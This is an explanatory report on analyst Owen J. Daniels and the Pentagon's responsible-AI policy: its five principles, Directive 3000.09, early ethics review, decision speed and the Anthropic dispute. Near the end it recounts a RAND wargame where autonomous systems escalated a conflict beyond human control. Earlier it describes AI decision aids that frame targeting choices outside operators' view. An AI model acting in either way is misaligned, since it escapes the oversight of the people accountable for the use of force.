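# Owen J. Daniels on responsible AI adoption in the US Department of Defense

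## Who is Owen J. Daniels, and what does the Pentagon mean by responsible AI?

Owen J. Daniels is an analyst of military technology and AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. Since 2020 he has written about how the US Department of Defense should design, test and adopt artificial intelligence. The department calls doing this safely and lawfully "responsible AI", a term that now covers a set of ethical principles, a memorandum, an implementation plan and an office. A separate, older directive covers autonomous weapons. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, a name used in recent presidential documents, but congressional auditors still use the older name.

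### Career and writings

Daniels studied international relations at Princeton, then worked as a defence researcher at the magazine Aviation Week and as an associate director at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. He then joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. According to his Atlantic Council biography, he worked at IDA on the ethics of AI and autonomy, norms for autonomous weapons, and joint operational concepts, which describe how the armed services should fight together. His 2020 article on early ethical review of military AI dates from these years.

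Daniels won the grand prize in the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation's paper competition in 2022 for research on AI and revolutions in military affairs, according to the National Endowment for Democracy, where he held a fellowship. Marshall ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, for four decades. Daniels joined CSET on a fellowship named after Marshall, where he also handled policy communications, and is now its Associate Director of Analysis. Polity Press scheduled his book on the uses and limits of military AI, *AI and the Future of War*, for 27 November 2026, but its publication on that date is unconfirmed.

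Only a minority of the written work that CSET lists under Daniels's name is about military subjects. This work includes a Lawfare article on whether AI will start a new revolution in military affairs, a Breaking Defense op-ed urging the Pentagon to adopt AI with a purpose in mind, an article in the Norwegian air power journal Luftled, and a Foreign Affairs essay with Margarita Konaev on Ukraine's summer counteroffensive. A 2023 essay on costly signals, which are commitments that a government suffers consequences for breaking, covers both military and civilian subjects.

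Much of Daniels's other work is about civilian regulation. He wrote with Jack Corrigan and with Dewey Murdick about the Supreme Court's Chevron decision and what it means for federal agencies that want to govern AI. He wrote alone about SB 1047, a California AI bill, and with Mia Hoffmann and Mina Narayanan about the 2025 Paris AI summit. China is the other large subject. He and Hanna Dohmen analysed its release of advanced open models, and he and Murdick analysed its limits on foreign access to public data. In 2026 reporters also asked him about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

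The list has no piece devoted to the department's 2022 responsible AI strategy. Daniels mostly approaches the Pentagon's principles indirectly, through how engineers design a system, how fast commanders expect to make decisions with it, and how the forces that use it organise themselves. His colleague Emelia Probasco examines the official documents line by line in a 2022 CSET paper.

### The five principles and how the military tests for them

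The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. Eight months later it published its first AI strategy, which promised principles to guide "human-centered" AI. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technology experts, drew up five principles in October 2019, according to CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022). The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020, a date given in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

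The principles are easiest to follow with one system in mind. Maven, a Pentagon project since 2017, picks out and identifies objects in imagery and video. For software of that kind, the principles work roughly as follows:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for the AI they build and use. An analyst who passes on a false report of a missile launcher cannot hand the blame to the software.
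- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. Developers check whether the software mistakes one region's farm trucks for military vehicles more often than another's.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and outsiders can audit its data, methods and documentation. After a wrong identification, an investigator can find out which footage went into training.
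- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them for as long as it is in service. Software that passed its trials over desert does not go to a snowbound front without new ones.
- Governable: the system does what its designers intended, and people can disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. An operator can cut the software out of the video feed once it starts reporting rocks as tanks.

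Engineers cannot build to these qualities without more detail. Probasco complained that they give too little guidance for the whole process from development through purchase to operations. Some of the words also have several meanings. "Governable", for example, covers both the off switch and a requirement that the system fulfil its intended function. She proposed borrowing narrower terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian standards agency, and keeping only "responsible" and "traceable" as specifically military ideas.

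Test and evaluation produces evidence about whether such words apply to a system. A test produces data, and an evaluation is a judgment about what the data mean for a particular use. Verification means checking whether the developers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it does the job its users need. In operational testing, the people who will use the system then try it under conditions close to those of real service, where an enemy may be trying to fool it.

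AI makes this harder because many systems are what engineers call brittle, meaning they do well on familiar inputs under controlled conditions but fail when something falls outside the assumptions behind them. A good laboratory score is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in combat. The meaning of a score also depends on what the system does. In Probasco's example, a 1 percent error rate means something different in a lethal system than in a tool that recommends supplies.

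### Directive 3000.09

The department's policy on autonomy in weapons is older and narrower than the principles. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Biden, approved the revised text on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

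The directive's categories depend on who chooses the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected; DefenseScoop (2023) gave "fire and forget" homing munitions as an example. Designers of both must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. The directive also calls for verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic operational testing.

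None of this bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to switch a weapon on. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the department's news service that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Garamone also quotes an official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. The directive and the five principles therefore only partly overlap. AI that schedules truck repairs, for example, falls under the principles but not the directive.

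The 2023 revision mainly changed procedure and imposed no major new limits on development. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding paragraphs on the ethical principles, a flowchart of go or no-go decisions for officials reviewing a weapon, and a working group to oversee the process.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. It also noted that "shall" had become "will" in the key sentence, a change an unnamed Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. The first objection seems to me the serious one, because testers cannot measure "appropriate" until someone says what it requires of a particular weapon. There is still a case for a loose word, since the crew of a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles has far less time to decide than the operator of a drone circling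 over a road.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande raise a newer objection, about scope, in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that officials read the definition as if it applied only to the drone or munition itself. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs a whole group of drones can also "select and engage", and they want the directive to say so. A July 2026 article in Just Security favours a smaller change, tightening the existing definitions because people routinely confuse the categories.

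### The 2021 memorandum, the 2022 strategy and the office in charge

In May 2021 Hicks issued a memorandum that reaffirmed the five principles and named six tenets for putting them into practice. The tenets are governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, cooperation inside and outside government, and the workforce. The memorandum has limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that it is "not a department instruction" and signals what the department thinks its staff should implement.

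The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, which are specific tasks such as building tools or setting up processes, and assigned each to a named office. As GAO summarises it, responsible AI is meant to speed up adoption because troops who trust a system will hesitate less to use it. On this view, careful testing and fast fielding usually support each other. Daniels's work often touches on the same question of how responsible AI affects adoption.

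Central responsibility lies with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The DoD Inspector General describes its job as leading data and AI strategy and policy, removing barriers to adoption, providing shared digital infrastructure, and spreading proven solutions. The CDAO writes the guidance on responsible AI, but the military services and defence agencies must find the people and money to carry it out. In November 2023, the office issued a data and AI adoption strategy, which GAO notes superseded the department's first AI strategy, from 2018.

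### What is in force in December 2026

The five principles remain in effect. GAO's October 2026 review treats them as current policy and defines responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. However, the department's January 2026 AI strategy expanded the term to include using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text had been made public by early December, and the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the last update to January 2023. The 2023 version is therefore the latest publicly known, although the Pentagon may have issued another without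 announcing it.

NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security. NSPM-11 instead requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them. Some of these requirements are close to the 2020 principles. "Controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, overlaps heavily with "governable". "Equitable" has no close counterpart. The memorandum forbids the use of AI to "embed ideological bias", which is different from software making more mistakes about one population than another.

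The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 strategy remain in effect, but compliance is uneven. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports some of their answers. Most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the answers show that gaps exist but not how common they are. The blog Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports from the same review that 29 of the strategy's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, and that the CDAO had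 been counting finished tasks without measuring whether they made AI more trustworthy.

The CDAO still exists but ranks lower in the department than it once did. The 2021 memorandum that created it was meant to produce what the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls an "empowered" office, and its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and some analysts feared that this would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office can now move more quickly. He may be right about delivering AI, but the office's Responsible AI Division, which promotes responsible use, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. GAO recommended that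 the CDAO address the shortage and settle the duties and meeting schedule of its coordinating forum. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

The principles, the directive and the strategy are the department's own policy, which a secretary can rewrite. Congress has so far mostly asked to be kept informed. For instance, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.

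The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would go further, writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spelling out some of what the phrase requires (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also make the directive's review process law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that these systems work against enemies who adapt, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

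The House committee's version is shorter and gives the Pentagon more discretion, directing it to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage. The act was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong safeguards in it.

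## How does Daniels want law, ethics and human responsibility built into military AI?

Daniels wants lawyers and ethicists to examine a military AI system before engineers settle its design, and again whenever the design changes. He made this case with Brian Williams, a colleague at IDA, in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020), which responded to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. The article came out a few weeks before the secretary of defense adopted the five ethical principles, and much of it concerns the gap between such principles and a working machine.

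### Starting before Milestone A

Military AI poses what Daniels and Williams call a chicken-and-egg problem. Experts know roughly what could go wrong, but they lack the technical detail to prevent it until a system takes shape. General principles do not solve this problem because they are hard to turn into specifications, as Probasco also complained, and judging a nearly finished system against them may produce an ambiguous answer.

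Early technical choices also have legal consequences that may not appear until much later. The article's example is a system that depends on neural networks to recognise human behaviour in images. If nobody has shown that such networks can tell a person running for shelter from a person running to attack, the design has this weakness from the day the developers choose that method. A reviewer brought in just before the system is fielded can approve or reject it, but can hardly ask for a different one.

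Review should therefore begin long before Milestone A, the formal decision that lets a defence programme start maturing its technology. It then follows a spiral, in which the team repeatedly builds a prototype, tests it and checks it for legal and ethical problems. Each time, the reviewers compare what the system can do with what it would ideally do, and with how well a human operator does the same job. An error rate means little without the human comparison, because a machine that misjudges one person in fifty might still make fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint.

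Daniels and Williams also list law as a requirement alongside computer vision and navigation, naming international humanitarian law, the laws of war and relevant court rulings on civil liability. Including law takes deliberate effort because the military sometimes sets requirements without working closely with policymakers or technical experts, according to *Toward a Balanced Approach*, a study of how those groups work together.

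### What developers would have to write down

Daniels and Williams use "explainability" to mean that developers should be able, from the outset, to describe in plain words what a system is for, which tasks it will perform, which technologies it relies on and what risks follow. This is simpler than the usual meaning in AI research, which is working out why a neural network gave a particular answer. Their model is the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, uses to evaluate proposals. For example, DARPA asks proposers to explain without jargon what the system is meant to do.

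The answers would go into a paper trail reserved for legal, moral and ethical concerns. It would list the system's essential components, the ways it might fail and the gaps in the research behind it. The format would be familiar to developers, who already keep "risk burn-down" documents that track technical problems and the work done to fix them. The paper trail would also help outside assessors, who struggle to work out what the whole system does when subcontractors use different names for the same component, as they often do.

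Reviewers also need to know what to look for. CNA (2021), a research organisation that works for the military, drew up categories of risk to consider before handing decisions to an autonomous system, so that officials can reduce each risk or knowingly accept it. A written record is most useful when officials accept a risk, because an investigator can later use it to find out who accepted the risk and why.

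To fill in the record, Daniels and Williams suggest that developers walk through a whole mission on paper, marking where control passes between human and machine, where the system makes a decision, and which features of the display might mislead an operator. One scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) shows what this could catch. An AI assistant tells an operator that a hostile convoy has passed set coordinates and now counts as a valid target. By then a person or a system has already identified the vehicles, located them and applied a rule about when to attack. If the operator sees only the conclusion, they can only decide whether to trust the message. A developer walking through the mission would notice this and might add the underlying images to the screen.

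The same exercise should identify gaps in knowledge. Daniels and Williams point to a lack of research on how reliably AI recognises certain kinds of human behaviour. One study of that question could serve many later systems, which would share its cost. Developers also often rely on soldiers' recollections of combat to learn about the places where a system will operate, and few data sets capture those conditions. Bias can pass from the system's output to the operator, and from the operator's assumptions into the system.

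### The test case: URSA

Daniels and Williams belonged to an IDA team that was already doing this kind of review for a DARPA programme, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). DARPA also funded the research behind the article, so they were partly vouching for their own work.

URSA was a reconnaissance system, not a weapon. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes the aim as finding and positively identifying hostile forces in a city before US troops come into contact with them. Philip Root, the army officer who managed the programme, compared it to a traffic checkpoint without the checkpoint. As he explained in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone spots an unknown person in the street, flies over and delivers a message such as "turn north". It watches how the person reacts and may repeat the message. The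 video, the location and a record of the person's responses then go to a human, who helps decide what to do. The system works with more autonomy while suspicion is low and hands over to people as suspicion rises.

Root's ethics advisers met before DARPA had any technical contractors. He told Federal Computer Week (2019) that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics then met every quarter to provide written technical guidance. Part of the panel's work was to make theories of harm usable for the contractors, who Root said "just want a number". A warning shot, for example, can do more harm than a spoken message.

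Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons who advised the programme, welcomed the early consultation but was surprised that this programme had sought it, since he thought supervised reconnaissance raised few hard ethical questions. He was comfortable with a machine that presents facts to people, but less comfortable with one that decides what the facts mean, such as whether someone is a combatant. URSA comes close to making such judgments. A person who ignores a drone's instruction may be hostile, or may be deaf, terrified or unable to understand the language. The operator makes the final decision, but starts from a record that can make any of these people look suspicious.

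The programme got at least as far as a demonstration. Lauren Williams (2019) reports in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* that four companies shared $22.6 million in the first phase. Kitware, a subcontractor, counts three teams in that phase and says only its own, led by SoarTech, went on to the second. In April 2023 DARPA showed the technology to senior leaders of the army's Military Police. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, who was there, wrote that they were "highly impressed" and were still discussing whether to try it in training exercises.

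Bennett gives no error rates, and DARPA's programme page reports no results. URSA is therefore good evidence that a programme can bring in ethicists before it hires engineers, but weak evidence that doing so produces a better machine. The difference may also be hard to measure. In 2024 DARPA began another programme, ASIMOV, to develop benchmarks for how well autonomous systems follow human ethical norms, and its manager said nobody knew whether this was possible.

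### The unidentified person

Daniels and Williams give an example in the article of a legal rule that becomes an engineering requirement. Under humanitarian law, they write, forces must treat an unidentified person as a civilian. If a system cannot identify someone with confidence, it must therefore check with a human before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers have to allow time for the system to send an alert and for the operator to review it.

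They give no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patrol walks at 1.5 metres a second behind a scouting robot, and the operator needs 20 seconds to receive and review an alert. The robot reaches a person standing still whom it cannot identify.

- If the robot is 60 metres ahead, the patrol arrives after 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 seconds. The operator finishes with 20 seconds to spare.
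- If the robot is 25 metres ahead, the patrol arrives after about 17 seconds, before the review is over.

The shortest lead that works is 1.5 × 20 = 30 metres. An engineer who chooses 25 metres, perhaps to save battery power or keep a radio link, has ruled out human review without discussing the law. The patrol could halt at every alert, but someone would have to write that into its procedures, and soldiers who keep stopping in a street are easy targets.

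Thirty metres is also too little if the person is walking towards the patrol. If both move at the same pace, the gap closes at 3 metres a second, so even 60 metres leaves only 20 seconds. Vehicles close the gap much faster. iHLS's *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare* describes a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour, which gives soldiers 15 seconds to work out whether it carries explosives or children. A 20-second review would end too late unless a sensor picked up the van almost 500 metres away.

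Weapons designers face a similar problem under Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text, which Scharre (2023) annotated, requires an autonomous weapon to stop or get more input from its operator if it can't complete an engagement within limits such as time and area. For that input to help, the design must leave the operator time to respond.

### Is early review worth the cost?

Daniels and Williams concede that all this looks onerous. Programmes may need more staff and documents, and the people who develop, buy and operate systems may have to change their procedures. But they argue that ethical problems do more damage when found late, because they can disrupt acquisition or stop a system from being deployed. Addressing them early also makes a later review under Directive 3000.09 easier.

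The patrol example supports them, since changing 25 metres to 60 on a drawing costs almost nothing, while a finished robot might need a new radio and a bigger battery. But the article has no figures for either cost and does not compare programmes with and without early review. Some early effort would also go into designs that engineers later drop for other reasons.

Delay also puts people at risk. While URSA was in development, soldiers kept looking for threats on foot, the danger it was meant to reduce. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns that the US military's edge may depend on how fast it builds and fields new technology. The case for a full review is strongest for systems that help decide what happens to people, and much weaker for software that orders spare parts. Daniels and Williams do not say how much lighter the process could be for such software.

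They also give the reviewers no power to stop a programme. A team under pressure could file its ethical documents on time without changing anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a firmer check for autonomous weapons, certification that requires developers to disclose their design choices before the government awards a contract. This has more force because a company that wants the contract must disclose them, but it comes later than the first discussions Daniels and Williams have in mind.

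### Who answers for a system in service?

Six years later, in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), Daniels said the Pentagon has been relatively forward-thinking about AI and accountability because troops avoid tools that they expect to get them into trouble. If they do not trust a tool, "they will fundamentally not use" it. So even a commander who cares only about adoption has a reason to settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. People also tend to trust machines too much, accepting their output without enough checking.

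Daniels said that humans are responsible for choosing to deploy AI in line with the laws of war. His wording, like that of Directive 3000.09, is about the decision to deploy. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and think tanks often cite a stricter Pentagon rule that does not exist. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Salon that the debate had retreated from humans "in the loop", who take part in each decision, to humans "on the loop", who supervise and can step in.

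Supervisors can correct only what they can see. Daniels pointed out that an AI system makes determinations of its own before a human decides, and that the human may not know about them. The problem can get worse when one company's model sits inside another's product, as Anthropic's Claude does in software from the data company Palantir. For example, an analyst who receives a list of ten suspected missile launchers can reject any of the ten, but cannot question the model's decision to leave an eleventh off the list, or why it ranked a school bus third. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes the same risk, that a human formally authorises the use of force after the system has already framed the choice.

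The method in "Day Zero Ethics" is also harder to apply to general-purpose models, because early review works best when developers build a system for a known mission. Anthropic made many of the choices that shape Claude before any particular military programme sought to use it, so a programme's reviewers are too late to influence them. They can still examine how another firm builds the model into its product, including what data the model receives, what the operator sees and what is logged.

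### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its model. Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*, reported for the Associated Press on 24 February that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use or risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Officials also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could give the military more authority over its products.

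Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held to two limits: no fully autonomous military targeting and no domestic surveillance of US citizens. He has argued that constitutional protections depend on humans who might refuse an illegal order, and that autonomous weapons could replace those humans. Hegseth had said in January that he wanted AI free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". In his view, contractors should not add limits beyond those set by law.

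Daniels told the Associated Press that Anthropic had little leverage because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept use for all lawful purposes, and that it risked losing influence over how the Pentagon adopts AI. Anthropic did have the advantage of being the first AI company approved for classified military networks. At the time, Google, OpenAI and xAI were working only on unclassified ones. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but perhaps not immediately. As of 24 February, neither side had given way.

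Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, concluded instead from the quarrel that Congress should oversee or regulate the Pentagon's use of AI more closely. Legislation would at least last longer than a contract or a company's terms of use.

### When does a public commitment count?

Other governments also have to decide whether to believe what the United States promises about military AI. Daniels took up this problem with Andrew Imbrie and Helen Toner in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief for CSET. Their answer is the costly signal, where the price of failing to follow through may be political, reputational or financial. One of their three case studies concerns military AI and autonomy. They distinguish four ways to make a signal costly:

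- Tying hands: a government commits itself in front of an audience, for example by publishing a policy or promising to test its models. Breaking its word then damages its reputation.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start, for instance by building large test facilities.
- Installment costs: it takes on payments that continue into the future, such as regular verification of its AI systems.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover the expense over time, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

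The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in February 2023, fits the description of tying hands. Its force depends on who would object if the United States broke it. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged the United States to make the declaration a joint one with its closest allies. Partners who had signed the same text would have more reason to object to a breach.

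A public commitment is weak when nobody can tell whether the government has kept it. Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment," so a rival would struggle to prove a violation. Evidence from a weapon's software would help, but releasing it could reveal how to defeat the weapon. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs governments have to manage.

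Commitments also lose value when a successor can easily drop them. After President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, other governments may give less weight to the next one. Money already spent on test ranges is harder to reverse, although the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational test office shows that a government can stop paying to use them.

Audiences may misread even a sincere signal. In their brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that some signals are unintentional, that companies and governments may see the costs differently, and that several messages sent at once can contradict each other. For example, a foreign ministry that had read the 2023 declaration could watch the Pentagon threaten Anthropic for refusing to support fully autonomous targeting. It might conclude that the United States was about to field such weapons, or only that the department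 objected to a contractor's terms. The three authors recommend rehearsing signals with allies and competitors in tabletop exercises, so that each side can learn how the other interprets them before a crisis.

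## Why does Daniels think decision speed is a poor measure of military AI?

Daniels thinks that a military that judges AI by how fast it produces decisions will pay too little attention to whether those decisions are right, well timed or safe. He made this argument in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021), an essay he wrote while still at IDA for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited research centre in Germany. He accepts that fast machines can be useful, but objects to the habit of describing military AI through the OODA loop, a model that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised for fighter pilots.

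### A duel between two pilots

Boyd's OODA loop divides a decision into four steps that a pilot repeats throughout a fight: observe, orient, decide and act. Suppose two similar jets are turning against each other. One pilot sees the other roll left (observe), recognises the start of a tighter turn (orient), chooses to climb instead of following (decide) and pulls back on the stick (act). The second pilot must now respond to the climb, but that response will be out of date if the first pilot has already begun another manoeuvre.

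Boyd had flown F-86 jets in Korea, where he saw that pilots who went through the steps faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge. They relied mostly on their eyes, early warning radar and limited radio. Raska (2025) explains in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that better equipment did not always help. The Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 percent of the time in Vietnam, while the navy's Top Gun training programme, which began in 1969, greatly improved results.

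Boyd kept revising the model until the 1990s and came to see orientation as its core. Orientation is how people use their culture, training and experience to make sense of what they observe. He argued that advantage came from disrupting the enemy's orientation, and that speed alone was not enough. *Boyd's OODA "Loop," Really Final Edition*, from Slightly East of New, a website devoted to Boyd's ideas, calls the loop "simply a schematic" of three processes and how they interact. Daniels's complaint about speed is therefore close to Boyd's later view, and applies mainly to the popular version of the loop, in which whoever completes it fastest wins.

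### How the loop became an argument for AI

Boyd's ideas influenced the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps' 1989 warfighting manual. In the 1990s they shaped network-centric warfare, the plan to link sensors and weapons so that forces could decide faster than their enemies.

AI seems to offer more speed at every step. Ukrainian forces use it to go through drone footage in seconds, a job that might take people hours, according to RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), also by Raska. Delaporte's *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (2026) describes how language models speed up the later steps by letting officers question large operational databases in ordinary language and quickly get possible courses of action.

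Some planners go further and treat speed as necessary for survival. A paper from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move too fast for unaided human thought, and that advantage is shifting to forces that can act coherently "at computational speed". Daniels understands the appeal, because the loop provides an easy way to compare two rivals that have access to similar technology.

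### Three objections to the framework

Daniels first objects that talk of "outpacing" an enemy's decision loop may imply that the enemy thinks as we do, with the same information and understanding of events. For example, a force might try to overwhelm an enemy headquarters with more moves than it can answer, but this would achieve little if the headquarters had already told its units to hold certain bridges whatever happens.

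He also argues that the quality and timing of a decision can matter more than its speed. A force that waits for a convoy to bunch up at a river crossing may stop all of it, when attacking as soon as the convoy appeared might have hit only one truck. Daniels warns that a military could go through its own decision loop so quickly that its actions no longer relate to what the enemy is doing.

The third objection is that a large operation involves many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another, whereas Boyd's pilot observed, decided and acted alone. Suppose a target needs 60 minutes of image analysis, 30 minutes of legal review and 30 minutes for an aircraft to arrive. AI that does the analysis in 6 minutes cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, which is useful but far short of a tenfold gain. If the analysts then find ten times as many targets, legal review will limit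 the pace, and commanders may press the lawyers to hurry. A false report at the start can also affect every decision that follows.

The Marine officers Greenwood and Hoffman value Boyd's theories but also see a problem here, and in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* they propose another model for strategy. A military can't easily avoid the problem by limiting AI to small tactical jobs. Johnson (2022) argues that the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgment will blur, so that tactical decisions made with AI are more likely to have unintended strategic consequences.

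### What a wrong decision costs

A hypothetical example shows when a faster staff is worth having. One staff makes six decisions an hour and gets 70 percent right, while another makes three and gets 95 percent right.

- The faster staff makes 6 × 0.70 = 4.2 right decisions an hour and 1.8 wrong ones.
- The slower staff makes 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 right decisions an hour and 0.15 wrong ones.

If each right decision gains 1 and each wrong one loses *c*, the faster staff's net gain is 4.2 − 1.8*c* and the slower staff's is 2.85 − 0.15*c*. The faster staff does better only if 1.35 is greater than 1.65*c*, so *c* must be below about 0.8.

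| Loss from a wrong decision | Faster staff's net gain per hour | Slower staff's net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.30 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.55 |
| 3 | −1.20 | 2.40 |

Sending a drone to look at an empty field does little harm, so the faster staff may be the better choice for reconnaissance. But the harm from firing on friendly troops or a school far outweighs the benefit of a successful strike.

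This argument doesn't count against AI that improves accuracy as well as speed. If a wrong decision counts as minus 2, the faster staff does better than the slower one once about 81 percent of its decisions are right. But a commander who measures only decisions per hour can't tell whether the staff has reached that accuracy. Daniels wants militaries to look at decision quality and how well the human-machine team performs.

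### Poor data, opaque models and automation bias

Daniels also objects that developers often lack good data, so a model may learn the quirks of its training examples (overfitting) or miss the pattern in them (underfitting). The developers' choice of examples can also introduce bias. In 2021 he considered image recognition "highly limited" outside certain conditions. Air University's *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming* also describes machine learning as often brittle, although it supports using AI to speed up decisions.

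Deep learning systems are also opaque, which makes it hard to explain their choices or test for unplanned behaviour. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that human-machine teams do better when people learn to recognise patterns in a system's behaviour than when the system tries to explain its reasoning.

More information can even slow people down. If AI produces a long list of findings and most have little value, someone still has to sort through them.

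Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, probably gets worse when operators must decide faster, because they have less time to look for mistakes. Giving them time to review an alert, as Daniels and Williams proposed, helps only if they use that time to question the alert.

The Patriot air defence system, meant to react in seconds, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were "in the loop" both times, but that automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system worked. After the second incident, the US military no longer trusted Patriot and in effect stopped using it for the rest of the invasion.

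### Escalation and the RAND wargame

Daniels worries most that fast machines could turn a crisis into a war, or make a war worse, before anyone decides to escalate. His main evidence is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US military.

Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

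The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended and that, Wong says, humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring, but Wong recalls that it was "a different game" once the fighting killed people.

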